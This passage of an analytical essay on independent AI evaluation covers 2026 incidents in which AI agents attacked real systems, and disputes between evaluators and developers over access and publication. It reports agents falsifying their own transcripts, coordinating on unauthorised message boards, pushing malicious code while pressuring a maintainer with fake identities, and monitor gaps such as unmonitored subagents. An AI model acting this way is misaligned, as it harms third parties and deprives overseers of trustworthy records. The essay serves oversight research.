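The extra visits changed the findings. The team learned only on the third that agents had succeeded in falsifying small parts of their own transcripts, which happened in about 7% of those it examined. It also discovered that a recurring name on the message board, which it had taken for a phase of a large project, usually referred to one agent that was organising much of the work.

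METR had no reported right to any of this additional time. OpenAI issued each invitation, and METR credits OpenAI's staff with being forthcoming during a busy period. METR did have some leverage, because an independent report with few conclusions would have been of little use to OpenAI after a very public security failure. An evaluator testing an unreleased model that nobody outside the company has heard of would have less leverage.

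### The limits that stayed in place

The three investigators got more time and data, but no one joined them. By the end, they had about 16 times as many transcripts as at the start, many of them millions of words long. OpenAI raised their processing limit tenfold over the three visits, and they used about $400,000 in free OpenAI model credits to have GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading.

The AI model that helped read the transcripts was an awkward choice, because copies of it made up about 5% of the agents in the attack. METR found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and could not rule out that it had given a misleading picture. The team would have needed far more people, or far more than six days, to do the work without it.

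The seven questions and the dates did not change either. The team noticed that a later set of agents had rediscovered the message board after 13 July and begun using it again. It had at least some of those messages but did not investigate them because they fell outside the agreed period. OpenAI has said publicly that agents compromised more of its own infrastructure after that date, and that they had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May. Those events were also out of scope, as were the origin of the behaviour in training and the quality of OpenAI's planned repairs. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full investigation of such an incident could take weeks or months.

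The team also couldn't question the model behind about 95% of the agents. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident, and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. This was a reasonable precaution, since the model had just helped attack another company. But it meant the team could only read what the model had done, not test what it would have done in slightly different circumstances.

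OpenAI used its broad redaction right when it reviewed the drafts. The team's private report contained over 100 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to thirty, citing intellectual property, so the team paraphrased others and marked the paraphrases. OpenAI also commented on structure, emphasis and tone, and the team made some changes in response.

METR says it stands by its conclusions, but a footnote acknowledges that while drafting, it was aware that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some of its judgement calls. Evaluators rarely admit this, and the pressure would have been weaker if return visits and the terms of publication had been guaranteed.

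### The UK institute's July runs

AISI's case began as a routine comparison. To try out a new cyber range (a simulated network on which agents practise hacking), AISI ran seven models on it and on an existing range. To measure the models' maximum capabilities, it gave them internet access and switched off the developers' cyber safeguards.

According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of the 122 runs, between 25 and 28 July. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to press a maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI has found no resulting harm but acknowledges that only human vigilance prevented it in several cases.

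On the morning of 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic. Within an hour, staff had ended every run and isolated the machines involved. They also disabled internal access to the most capable models. AISI later notified GitHub, which hosts the software project, and contacted other affected parties.

The finding ended the testing, but staff then went back through all 122 runs, and AISI began auditing past evaluations for similar behaviour it might have missed. AISI could do this on its own authority because it controlled the machines. An evaluator working on a developer's systems might have to ask someone else to stop a run, and that person needs to be reachable in an emergency.

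Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, accounted for 17 of the 19 actions, spread over nine of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for the other two, in one of its 35 runs. The runs were not independent, because one agent left behind accounts and instructions that later agents found and used. AISI had also misconfigured the task in some runs, so that the agent wrongly believed the task had no legitimate solution, although agents also misbehaved in some correctly configured runs. Mythos 5's results therefore can't be read simply as a rate of about one run in five. Repeating the same test a few hundred times would have made that figure more precise without fixing these flaws, and might have led to more attacks.

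AISI says it can't yet tell how likely the behaviour is elsewhere, or when the agents understood that they were acting on the real world. It planned an independent review by METR and was still working out the scope when it published.

### Anthropic stops its cyber tests

OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face attack on 21 July prompted Anthropic to review its own records. Anthropic began on 23 July, found signs that day that models had reached the internet during tests, and stopped all cyber evaluations. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that by the following day the company had found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into the systems of real organisations while working in, or with, a test environment belonging to Irregular, an outside evaluation company.

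Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left the connection open. The review covered 141,006 runs, six of which were involved in the incidents. The earliest incident dated from April, and neither company had noticed any of them at the time. The two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed either.

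Anthropic halted its tests on a Thursday but did not notify Irregular and the affected organisations until the following Monday, 27 July. In between, AISI started the runs described above. Mythos 5 was involved in one of Anthropic's incidents and in most of AISI's. It isn't clear from the two accounts whether Anthropic warned AISI before the 28th, and a warning might have made no difference, since AISI had not closed its internet connection after OpenAI's public disclosure. Still, the overlap suggests adding to the notice part of a rule that when a model does something dangerous in a test, other evaluators running the same model should hear about it at once, even if the details have to wait.

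In August, while gathering transcripts for an independent review by METR, Anthropic found a set that its first scan had missed. The set contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened the search beyond its original plan, to about 481 million transcripts, some 3,400 times as many as before. An automated first pass selected 9.2 million of them for Claude to read, and the second pass found no further incidents of similar severity.

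This is by far the largest expansion in the four cases, and Anthropic decided on it alone. METR had not yet examined anything, but having to give an outsider a full set of records had already exposed a gap in Anthropic's own work.

Anthropic's agreement with METR for that review is broader than the one METR had at OpenAI. It covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets employees share confidential information. It runs for eight weeks, and the parties can extend it by mutual agreement. Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as METR thinks necessary, but it could still refuse an extension.

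The longer investigation also changed Anthropic's explanation of the incidents. In July, Anthropic had called them closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, mainly because the models kept stating that their surroundings were simulated. Its researchers then restarted Mythos 5 from various points in its transcript, with clearer evidence that the systems were real. The model usually continued, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now says it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed.

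METR could not run this experiment on the deactivated model at OpenAI. A written rule could prevent this by requiring the developer to keep a copy of any model involved in a serious incident, unavailable for ordinary use but accessible to investigators under supervision.

### Conditions for continuing and for starting again

External cyber evaluations at Anthropic had resumed by 31 August, so the halt lasted at most 39 days. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out what it now asks of every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards:

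- run tests in a sealed environment by default, and check the seal before every evaluation;
- look for weaknesses in that environment beforehand, under close human supervision;
- confirm that the task has a solution;
- state in the prompt which targets and actions are allowed;
- monitor each run as it happens, and stop it if the model leaves the agreed scope.

Where a test needs the internet, Anthropic will work with the evaluator to determine whether they can reliably catch and halt a run that goes wrong. The list seems sensible and addresses July's failures fairly directly. Open connections, impossible tasks and late detection all contributed to AISI's incident, and Anthropic's tests had at least the open connections and late detection.

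The process for restarting is less clear. Anthropic does not say when testing restarted, who decided that the conditions had been met, or whether anyone outside the company checked. It describes the pause in its internal cyber evaluations as brief, which suggests that it could test its models for some time while outside evaluators could not. Nothing indicates that Anthropic used the halt to avoid scrutiny, and it published much that was embarrassing. But another developer could use an open-ended safety halt to block an evaluation that was going badly. A rule could guard against this by giving the developer a deadline for its list of repairs and naming an outside person to confirm that they are complete.

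A restart condition is more useful if it requires that the new controls would have stopped the incident that caused the halt, rather than only that monitoring is in place. When Anthropic tested its new controls against the original incidents, its live monitors reliably caught the behaviour, but one type of monitor that reviews transcripts afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, the one that worried Anthropic most. Either type would have met a condition that only required monitoring.

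The cases also expose a weakness in the invented two-week test. Under its terms, a single unauthorised login led to 600 fresh runs the next day, during which the agent made nine more unauthorised logins. If the servers had belonged to another company, the evaluator would have caused nine more real break-ins by trying to measure their frequency. Before the extra runs, the evaluator should therefore confirm that the agent can't reach anything real, and should stop if nobody can confirm it.

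In the meantime, an evaluator can read existing transcripts without risking a new attack, as AISI and Anthropic both did on a large scale. It can also rebuild the incident in a simulation. When Anthropic simulated the incident, Mythos 5 took severely harmful action in roughly 80% of attempts at one scenario, and two newer models behaved in similar ways roughly 30% of the time. This evidence is weaker than a live test would provide, because the newer models always wrote, before doing harm, that the environment was simulated.

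A paused evaluation could restart in stages, with sealed tests first and anything that needs the internet last. Anthropic took a similar approach after pausing some of its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. It resumed most of the training but kept certain environments closed until a person had reviewed them.

A five-week halt, however, would last longer than the entire hypothetical test and take up most of Transluce's six weeks at OpenAI. Unless the terms pause the access period during a safety halt, the evaluator could comply with every condition and still lose access before the tests resumed.

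## How do disputes over scope, access and authority arise?

In the four cases from 2026, evaluators and developers mostly worked well together once the work had begun. The open disagreements came that autumn, while Anthropic and OpenAI were negotiating longer engagements inside their offices. Most of the public evidence comes from unnamed sources or from people OpenAI had just dismissed, and the companies have responded to only some of it.

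The table sorts disputes by what the two sides contest, which affects who is suited to settle them. A technical expert could rule on whether a strange result is real, for example, but would have no special insight into whether a company should reveal a trade secret.

| Question in dispute | The evaluator might argue | The developer might argue | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the trigger occurred? | The result is real and serious | The test was faulty | Foreseen only |
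| How broad should the follow-up be? | Other models and dates may show the same problem | The agreed questions don't cover them | Hugging Face investigation |
| Is the requested information necessary? | The risk depends on it | Other evidence would do, and this could leak | Talks in October 2026 |
| Whom may the evaluator speak to? | Staff know what the records leave out | Staff also know secrets | Dismissals at OpenAI; November terms |
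| What may the evaluator publish? | Readers need the evidence | The evidence reveals how the model works | Talks in October 2026 |
| Is there enough evidence? | The test was too short | The launch can't wait | A pre-release test of OpenAI's Astra |
| May the evaluator ask at all? | The finding justifies the request | The contract covers named tasks only | Mostly foreseen |

### Disagreements about the investigation

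None of the published terms contains a trigger, so disputes over whether one has occurred remain hypothetical. They would probably depend on the kind of judgement that Anthropic had to revise after its models' break-ins. A developer can sincerely think that a faulty test produced a result, and will then see little reason to pay for more runs.

The breadth of METR's Hugging Face investigation caused friction, some of it inside OpenAI. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, an article from The Wall Street Journal, reports that Mia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outside groups from seeing the company's intellectual property, while Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher there, worried that METR wouldn't get enough access. OpenAI settled on a limited inquiry and made Korbak part of the team that worked with METR. An evaluator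 may therefore have allies inside the company who know what it should ask for, but it may also lose them, as METR soon did.

It is harder to settle whether an evaluator needs certain information when the developer's secret is also the source of the risk. Current models usually write out their reasoning before they answer, and evaluators read this "chain of thought" for signs of deception. Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic negotiate landmark deal to stress-test each other's AI models* describes a technique called recurrent depth, in which a model processes a question repeatedly before it generates an answer. This can improve the model's abilities but also make it harder to monitor. An evaluator who wants to know whether the written reasoning still shows what the model is doing clearly has reason to ask about its architecture. But Anthropic withholds architecture even from METR because it considers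 the risk of a leak too high.

Both positions are reasonable, and sometimes a different test could satisfy both. The evaluator could give the model problems of increasing difficulty, forbid it to write anything but the answer, and see where it starts to fail. This would roughly measure how much the model can work out without writing down its reasoning, and wouldn't reveal how it does so. It wouldn't show whether the next version will be worse, which is the question that knowledge of the design would help most to answer.

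Whether evaluators can gather enough evidence often depends on how much time they have. KPBS's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, a report by the US public radio network NPR, describes SecureBio's test of Astra before its public release. OpenAI agreed to five business days. SecureBio cut the scope of its work and ended up with four. AEF-1, a set of minimum operating conditions that several evaluators have adopted, says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release.

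SecureBio had a fifth of the time that the standard suggests. If it had found something alarming on the third day, it would have had one day left to find out how common the problem was. A schedule this short prevents follow-up tests without anyone refusing them, because there is no time to request them.

### Who controls the report

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI said days later that assessors should have "editorial independence". But on 13 October, Reuters reported that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish in private negotiations (The Indian Express ran the article as *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*). Two people with knowledge of the talks said that the companies were asking for strict editorial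 control as late as 5 October.

Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, which leaves open that it described some of them. The company said that in its current talks with evaluators it already knew, the evaluators controlled their methods, criteria, conclusions and what they published. It reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new firms while they learned how its models work and built a relationship with it. OpenAI said that it did not seek to approve the full text of reports, but that it redacted confidential information and evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

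Anthropic's position seems to have changed quickly. One source said its talks with some evaluators had changed by 8 October. A week later, the company announced that it could not veto METR's findings and could require only narrow redactions. The shift began before the Reuters article appeared, so the article can't have caused it, although reporters' questions may have contributed. Evaluators had also pressed publicly, issuing a letter in September that demanded independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. More than 200 researchers eventually signed it. According to Reuters, the day before Anthropic's announcement, METR proposed that developers allow timely publication and private interviews with staff.

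Amodei's principle now applies to METR but not to SecureBio, which still needs approval to publish. Anthropic explains the difference by saying that trust takes time. That is plausible, but it leaves a new evaluator with an unwelcome finding in a weak position.

OpenAI's November agreement with Transluce sets a stricter limit. Transluce has editorial control over its report, but it may not publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, even if it finds that one deceives its users. The complete findings go to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. This is the clearest escalation term in any of the published agreements, and it applies whatever the finding is. But the committee receives a report at the end of the work, and the published terms don't require it to respond.

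### Three dismissals

Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed Korbak and two other safety researchers, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR and Redwood during the Hugging Face investigation, and Balesni says he also worked on investigating the attack.

OpenAI says the three researchers violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. Its 9 October statement, reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026), refers to "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the researchers had described, and denies that the company has ever dismissed anyone for raising concerns. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), OpenAI also told NPR that the three had broken policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group.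 OpenAI did not say publicly what the information was.

The dismissals followed a leak inquiry, which the Hindustan Times article describes. On 1 September, The Information, a technology news site, reported that Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Within weeks, OpenAI's security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones. The staff found that some of the three had used disappearing messages on Signal, a private messaging app, to talk to Ryan Greenblatt, a Redwood researcher whom METR had brought in to analyse the Hugging Face logs. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. Greenblatt denies giving confidential information to The Information, and the three deny sharing any with outsiders.

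Korbak says OpenAI told him it fired him because of how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post that The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces. Balesni says the company told him he talked too much to outside safety organisations. He says OpenAI had authorised him to speak to Greenblatt about a proposal to keep models' reasoning readable, and that he had first removed company secrets from the proposal.

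Wang's case has less to do with evaluators. She says OpenAI dismissed her for repeatedly opening an executive's email, using access she had asked the company to remove nearly a year earlier. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the access itself was not the problem. She also said Signal was not an approved channel, but that its use was not the only reason for the dismissals.

These accounts can be partly reconciled, because someone can break a rule on sensitive information while doing an authorised job, and a company can enforce a rule more strictly against its critics than against other staff. No public evidence shows whether either happened here. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes thezvi, concedes in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that OpenAI may have legal and ethical reasons to keep quiet. He adds that the company's warm agreement with the researchers' recommendations is weak evidence, because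 it would have expressed agreement whatever it thought.

Balesni and Korbak both worried that OpenAI would use their dismissal as a pretext to pull back from METR, but METR was among the four assessors that the company announced in November. The effect on other staff is harder to judge. Korbak, who is not a neutral witness, says that former colleagues are now afraid to talk to third parties. That fear could arise whether or not the dismissals were justified. An engineer who sees a colleague lose his job after working with an evaluator, and can't find out which rule he broke, has good reason to say as little as possible to the next evaluator.

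The researchers' letter therefore asked OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. OpenAI's November terms for Apollo partly do this by listing approved contacts. But the rule that Apollo must involve OpenAI first may discourage an engineer who isn't on the list from reporting a problem that his managers would rather ignore. The dispute also reached Congress. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*, reported on 31 October that twenty House Democrats had asked Altman to protect whistleblowers and to keep OpenAI's model pause in place until independent oversight existed.

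### What Altman promised

On 12 September, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to match Anthropic's plan to give independent evaluators employee-like access. When OpenAI announced its four agreements on 16 November, critics immediately compared them with the pledge.

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors had very narrow scopes and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. None could read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. Boise State Public Radio also quotes Korbak as saying that embedded auditing would achieve its aims only if auditors really had an employee's access "as opposed to being hired to do a specific job". He called Altman's pledge an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to walk back quietly.

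OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships over time, and that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads its frontier assurance work, said assessors were getting deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models, which were chosen because they mattered most for the claims being assessed.

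The critics are right that the November terms do not meet the pledge. Transluce, one of the four assessors, says its own access is not comparable to employee-like access. The lack of a standard may explain why the terms vary so much between assessors, but the phrase "employee-like" is fairly clear. METR had defined it in October as access "comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would typically have", a definition that Mother Jones quotes. Anthropic had also granted something close to this access a month before OpenAI's announcement.

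OpenAI's promise to deepen the relationships has some support, since Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot in early 2027 with a fuller assessment and broader access, although they have not settled the details. The reported pledge also had no deadline. Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, is pleased that the assessments are happening with credible partners and without legal compulsion, but finds it telling that OpenAI presented them as fulfilling the White House Accord and didn't mention the pledge. The Accord is much easier to satisfy than the pledge because it is a one-page voluntary agreement that calls for independent evaluation but doesn't specify how to conduct it.

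Secrecy aside, a decent argument for narrow access is that a small team with a list of specific claims will probably resolve them, while the same team with access to the whole company might spend four months learning how it works. Narrow access becomes a disadvantage when the team finds something that isn't on the list. An employee could search Slack to see whether another team had found the same thing, but an assessor has to work out whom to ask. Von Arx similarly says that interviews help evaluators find their blind spots.

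### The case for refusing

Developers have strong reasons to refuse some requests. The most valuable secrets in AI are often ideas that fit in a sentence, such as which training method works at large scale, and a company can't take back an idea once an evaluator has learned it. An evaluator who learned at one developer that an expensive approach had failed could save a rival months of work without copying a file, perhaps just by showing doubt when the rival proposed it. Evaluators are mostly small nonprofits, so they couldn't pay damages that came close to covering the loss.

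Such leaks are more likely because the field is small. It consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide, according to Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent verification of AI. METR has disclosed that it works from a research centre that also hosts AI company staff, and that some people on one of its projects had close personal relationships with company staff, KPBS reports. These ties are hard to avoid when so few people have the expertise, and information can pass through them without anyone acting dishonestly.

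Secrecy can also improve safety. When The Information published its story about Astra, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called the reporting confused, but he also worried about starting an industry-wide race to build models that nobody can monitor. If a technique makes models both stronger and more opaque, a report that describes it well enough to warn the public may also persuade rivals to copy it. Publishing details of an unrepaired security flaw, or of exactly how a model escaped a test, carries a similar danger.

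Other refusals protect customers, who did not agree to have evaluators read their data. Developers also have reason to withhold a lawyer's advice, because sharing it with a third party can forfeit its legal protection. That matters to a company that California is suing over the incidents evaluators want to examine. OpenAI and Anthropic are cautious about giving access even to each other. Mint reports that they have been negotiating a deal to test each other's models, but it would cover only models already on sale, allow testing only through the ordinary customer interface, and give neither company the right to keep the data.

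These concerns justify tight control over who sees a secret and what information leaves the company. They are a weaker reason to exclude independent evaluators entirely, and they don't explain why the developer alone should decide which requests are too sensitive. A company may honestly overestimate the value of a secret that would embarrass it. The precautions can also hinder evaluation. According to The Indian Express, the October talks covered having company employees observe embedded evaluators at work, and barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. With an observer present, the interviews METR wants would not be private. A ban on working for two developers at once could have prevented METR's overlapping engagements with Anthropic and OpenAI, and in such a small field it would leave few qualified people for other engagements. OpenAI's November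 protocols include "cool off periods", which may be a milder version of this ban.

### Whether an evaluator may ask at all

Transluce's terms let it request more access during its work, and OpenAI decides whether to grant each request. Without an explicit right to ask, a developer could treat a request as an attempt to rewrite the contract and refer it to its lawyers. Transluce will also report publicly what it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. That gives OpenAI a reason to consider each request properly.

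The developer has most of the power when negotiating the contract. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and can almost dictate terms. He thinks only a legal mandate for outside evaluations would change this. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access has downsides.

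Government institutes have somewhat more influence, but perhaps no more authority, since their agreements with OpenAI are also voluntary. If an institute asked for a model a month before release and received it a week before, it would be in much the same position as SecureBio, unless the unpublished texts give it further rights. But it could complain to officials and ministers with whom the developer has other reasons to stay on good terms. It is difficult for outsiders to learn how such disagreements end, because both sides may prefer to settle them quietly. Late or partial access would become public only if the institute mentioned it in its results.

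### What a refused evaluator can do

An evaluator would normally start with an appeal if the terms provide for one. Transluce can take a disagreement about access or redactions to its contact at OpenAI, then to executives and the Safety and Security Committee. If that fails, it can go to the committee directly. The appeal stays within OpenAI's structure but reaches people further from the launch. None of these steps has a published deadline.

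After a final refusal, the evaluator's easiest response is to publish a limitation statement. Apollo Research calls its right to publish one an essential part of its pilot at OpenAI. The statement can be very informative if it names the refused request and the conclusion that the refusal weakened. SecureBio's disclosure that it had four days is a good example, because readers can compare that with the standard's 20 days. But the evaluator still doesn't get the information, and its name remains on an assessment that people may cite without the caveats. A long list of limitations can also make it look as if the evaluator agreed to a job it couldn't do.

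Objecting publicly puts more pressure on the developer but also puts more of the evaluator's future work at risk. The evaluator also has to leave out the confidential facts that would make the objection persuasive. The evaluators' joint letter in September reduced the risk to each of them, since a company can easily stop inviting one critic but would struggle to replace most of the field. A joint letter works better for objecting to general conditions than for a dispute over one set of logs.

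An evaluator can also withdraw. It then loses its access, any free computing and probably the next invitation, and the public doesn't learn what the unfinished work would have revealed. Evaluators with wider commercial ties have more to lose. Accenture, which owns Faculty, for example, has a separate business relationship with Anthropic to promote Anthropic's AI tools to companies. Withdrawal would hurt the developer most after it has announced the evaluator's name, and least when another firm is ready to take the job on the same terms. The confidentiality clauses may outlast the engagement and prevent the evaluator from fully explaining why it left. An evaluator that wants its threat to withdraw to be credible should therefore negotiate, before it starts, the right to announce its departure and give the reason in general terms.

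## What written procedures have been proposed?

An evaluator negotiating its terms can borrow from several recent proposals. Most date from 2026, and some appeared during the weeks when Anthropic and OpenAI were working out their agreements. The proposals broadly agree that the parties should settle access in advance and that serious findings should reach someone senior. They differ most over what happens when the developer objects to something the evaluator wants. Many come from evaluators or from researchers who favour more outside testing, so a developer could fairly treat them as one side's opening offer.

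### What starts further work

The most detailed proposal is by Charnock and colleagues, most of whom work at GovAI, an AI governance research organisation. They suggest that a developer and an evaluator agree in advance on events that should prompt an extra review. Their examples include a large jump in a model's capabilities, a change in agents' permissions or in how the developer monitors them, a serious incident, and evidence that a safety control has failed. When an agreed event occurs, the developer would notify the evaluator, and the two would decide whether a new review is necessary and how broad it should be.

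That last step makes the procedure weaker than it first appears, because the trigger only starts a discussion about testing. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that the two sides may disagree about whether testing is needed and how broad it should be. A review can't take place on the developer's premises unless the developer agrees, so without a further rule the developer's view prevails.

AISI has its own list of events that call for testing. It includes models that beat the previous best during training or use, and significant changes to a released system, such as adding web search or a service that lets customers fine-tune the model. It also includes developments outside the company, such as a new way to get around safeguards. These outside developments are easy to forget when drafting a contract, but they can make a model more dangerous in users' hands even if its developer changes nothing.

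Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose that auditors list the assumptions behind each finding, and that a finding lapse automatically, without negotiation, once an important assumption no longer holds. Suppose an audit in June finds the monitoring of an agent adequate, on the assumption that the agent can't browse the web. If the developer gives the agent a browser in July, the June finding expires.

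The developer doesn't have to get a new audit, but it can no longer cite the old one. This seems a good default for a voluntary scheme because the developer loses something whether or not it consents. Someone still has to notice changes such as the browser, so Brundage and colleagues want automatic monitoring of the things that change fastest and occasional deep reviews of slower matters such as governance.

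### How long the testing continues

Charnock and colleagues compare reviews of fixed length with flexible and continuous ones. A flexible review continues until the evaluator meets criteria that the parties set at the start, such as answering each question to an agreed level of confidence. A maximum length, or a requirement that both sides agree to an extension, keeps the commitment from becoming open-ended.

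A flexible review can expand a test without anyone declaring a trigger. In the invented two-week test, suppose the evaluator had to continue until it could say with 95% confidence that the agent exceeds its permissions in fewer than 1% of runs. With no incidents, it would need 299 runs, again assuming the runs are independent. One stray login would raise that to 473, and a second to 628. The evaluator would keep testing under a rule the developer had accepted months before.

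The terms should also let the evaluator stop once it can show that the rate is above the limit. The agent in that test made unauthorised logins in about 1.5% of the fresh runs, so the evaluator would probably never have shown that the rate was below 1%. With only the existing criterion, it would have kept testing until it reached the maximum, long after the result was clear. The choice between the two safeguards also matters, because requiring mutual agreement gives the developer a veto when it has most reason to use one, whereas a maximum length leaves the evaluator in control until a known date.

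Charnock and colleagues prefer continuous assessment, in which evaluators stay at the company indefinitely and publish a detailed report at least every quarter. Serious incidents or major changes would prompt a targeted investigation under the existing contract. The evaluators could also follow a repair to completion and check months later that it still works. Charnock and colleagues regard flexible reviews, repeated on a schedule and after certain events, as a stopgap.

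Giving evaluators permanent desks at a company takes a lot of staff time on both sides, and evaluators who eat lunch with the company's engineers every day may become reluctant to embarrass them. Charnock and colleagues suggest that the evaluators' colleagues from outside the company periodically review the findings, or that evaluators rotate. Rotation is difficult in a small field because each new evaluator has to learn the developer's systems from the beginning.

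### Who has to give a reason

Several proposals accept that an evaluator will need access that nobody foresaw, but they differ on who has to make the case. Charnock and colleagues start from employee-like access. The developer would grant any further request for relevant information unless it had a specific reason to refuse, which it would have to share with the evaluator. The Frontier Model Forum instead starts from the minimum information necessary.

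These starting points matter most when neither side knows what the information contains. On day nine of the invented test, the evaluator asks for the logs of a server it has never seen. Under the Forum's principle, the evaluator must show that the logs are necessary, which is hard to do before reading them. Under the GovAI proposal, the developer must explain what is wrong with sharing them, and the evaluator can then suggest a way around the problem. For example, if the developer says the logs contain customer data, that is a good reason to withhold the raw logs but not a copy with that data removed.

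However, the GovAI rule sets no deadline for the developer to answer, and Charnock and colleagues admit that requests could delay a review. Even a developer with a good reason for refusing would use up most of a two-week test if it took eight days to explain.

Evaluators would accept fairly tight security in exchange for broad access. They would work on company-managed devices, with limits on what they could copy and take off site. The company would log their activity and use anomaly detection to spot anyone who strays beyond the agreed review. An evaluator chasing an unexpected finding will look a lot like one who is straying, so alerts that automatically cut off access will tend to stop evaluators just as they are pursuing such a finding. It would be better for an alert to prompt a phone call, with access continuing unless a named person decides otherwise.

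Brundage and colleagues would give the auditor more control. Auditors would follow a standard process but choose their own methods and criteria, and could adjust the scope as issues emerge. The company would have structured opportunities to correct factual errors but could not influence the conclusions. Under these terms, the auditor would decide whether to follow the stray login to another model, but would still need the company to grant access.

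The paper also sorts audits into four AI Assurance Levels, according to how much confidence they justify:

- AAL-1 is the best of current practice, and the paper recommends it as a baseline for frontier developers in general.
- AAL-2 takes in more non-public information and more of the company, and relies less on the company's own statements. It is the near-term goal for the leading developers.
- AAL-3 and AAL-4 aren't yet feasible. At AAL-4, an auditor could rule out any significant deception by the company.

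If the levels came into wide use, an auditor that had agreed to work at AAL-2 but was refused the logs it needed could simply issue its report at AAL-1. Readers would understand the lower level at a glance, whereas few of them would study a page of limitations.

### Claims that a test can break

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators verify or falsify a developer's safety claims about its own models and report publicly on the outcome. It focuses on scheming, in which a model covertly subverts its developers to pursue goals they didn't intend. Apollo warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if findings have little influence on development decisions.

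The four claims that OpenAI adopted in November for its pilot with Apollo closely follow Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026), published on 1 October. According to the paper, a developer must be able to make all four claims confidently to continue developing frontier AI safely, so a developer with a failed claim can't safely continue, at least until it has fixed the problem. The pilot's public terms attach no such consequence to a failed claim. Apollo will report on the claims, and OpenAI will decide how to respond.

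Claims make useful triggers because the developer has already committed to them. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) applies the method to the AI monitors that watch a company's internal agents. (Marius Hobbhahn is Apollo's chief executive.) It lists six claims, including that the monitors cover every internal use of AI, would detect a rogue agent operating inside the company, and are themselves trustworthy. The claims concern whether people would notice an incident and disclose it properly, and do not address containment, such as sealed test environments that limit the damage.

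METR's three weeks at Anthropic in the spring show how such a claim might work. The METR evaluator found a bug that left calls by subagents, the helpers an agent starts for parts of a task, unmonitored. The evaluator also found that changing a single setting made an agent's traffic appear to come from elsewhere and bypass the monitor entirely. If Anthropic had formally claimed that its monitors covered everything, either finding would have disproved the claim, and the two sides could have skipped arguing about whether the finding was serious enough to count.

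Anthropic fixed the subagent bug less than 24 hours after METR identified it, according to Charnock and colleagues. A rule that required only a fix would not be enough, because the developer's claim might still be false for another reason. One person had found two separate gaps in coverage within three weeks, so there were probably more. A better rule would require the developer to restate its claim after the fix, then give the evaluator time to look for similar gaps and check records from the period when the gap was open.

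Other claims are harder to use. A claim that monitors would catch a rogue agent can be partly wrong, since a monitor that catches 95 attempts out of 100 is useful but not reliable. One clear example would refute the claim that models never attempted subversion during internal use, but an evaluator can read transcripts for months without establishing it. The evaluator should therefore report how thoroughly it searched, or readers may take "we found no counterexample" for proof.

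A developer can also respond to a failed claim by narrowing it, for instance to "monitors cover every internal use except subagents". This may be the honest thing to do, but it shouldn't count as passing. An evaluator could publish the original claim beside the new one so that readers don't mistake the change for a pass.

The approach has some support on the developer's side. OpenAI thinks the most useful evaluation reports specify the claim behind the test set-up, and notes that the harness, the software that gives a model tools and tracks its work, can change results considerably. That is true, and it gives a developer plausible grounds to dispute nearly any failed claim. The parties would benefit from agreeing on the harness before testing, when neither knows whom it will favour.

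### The strictest default

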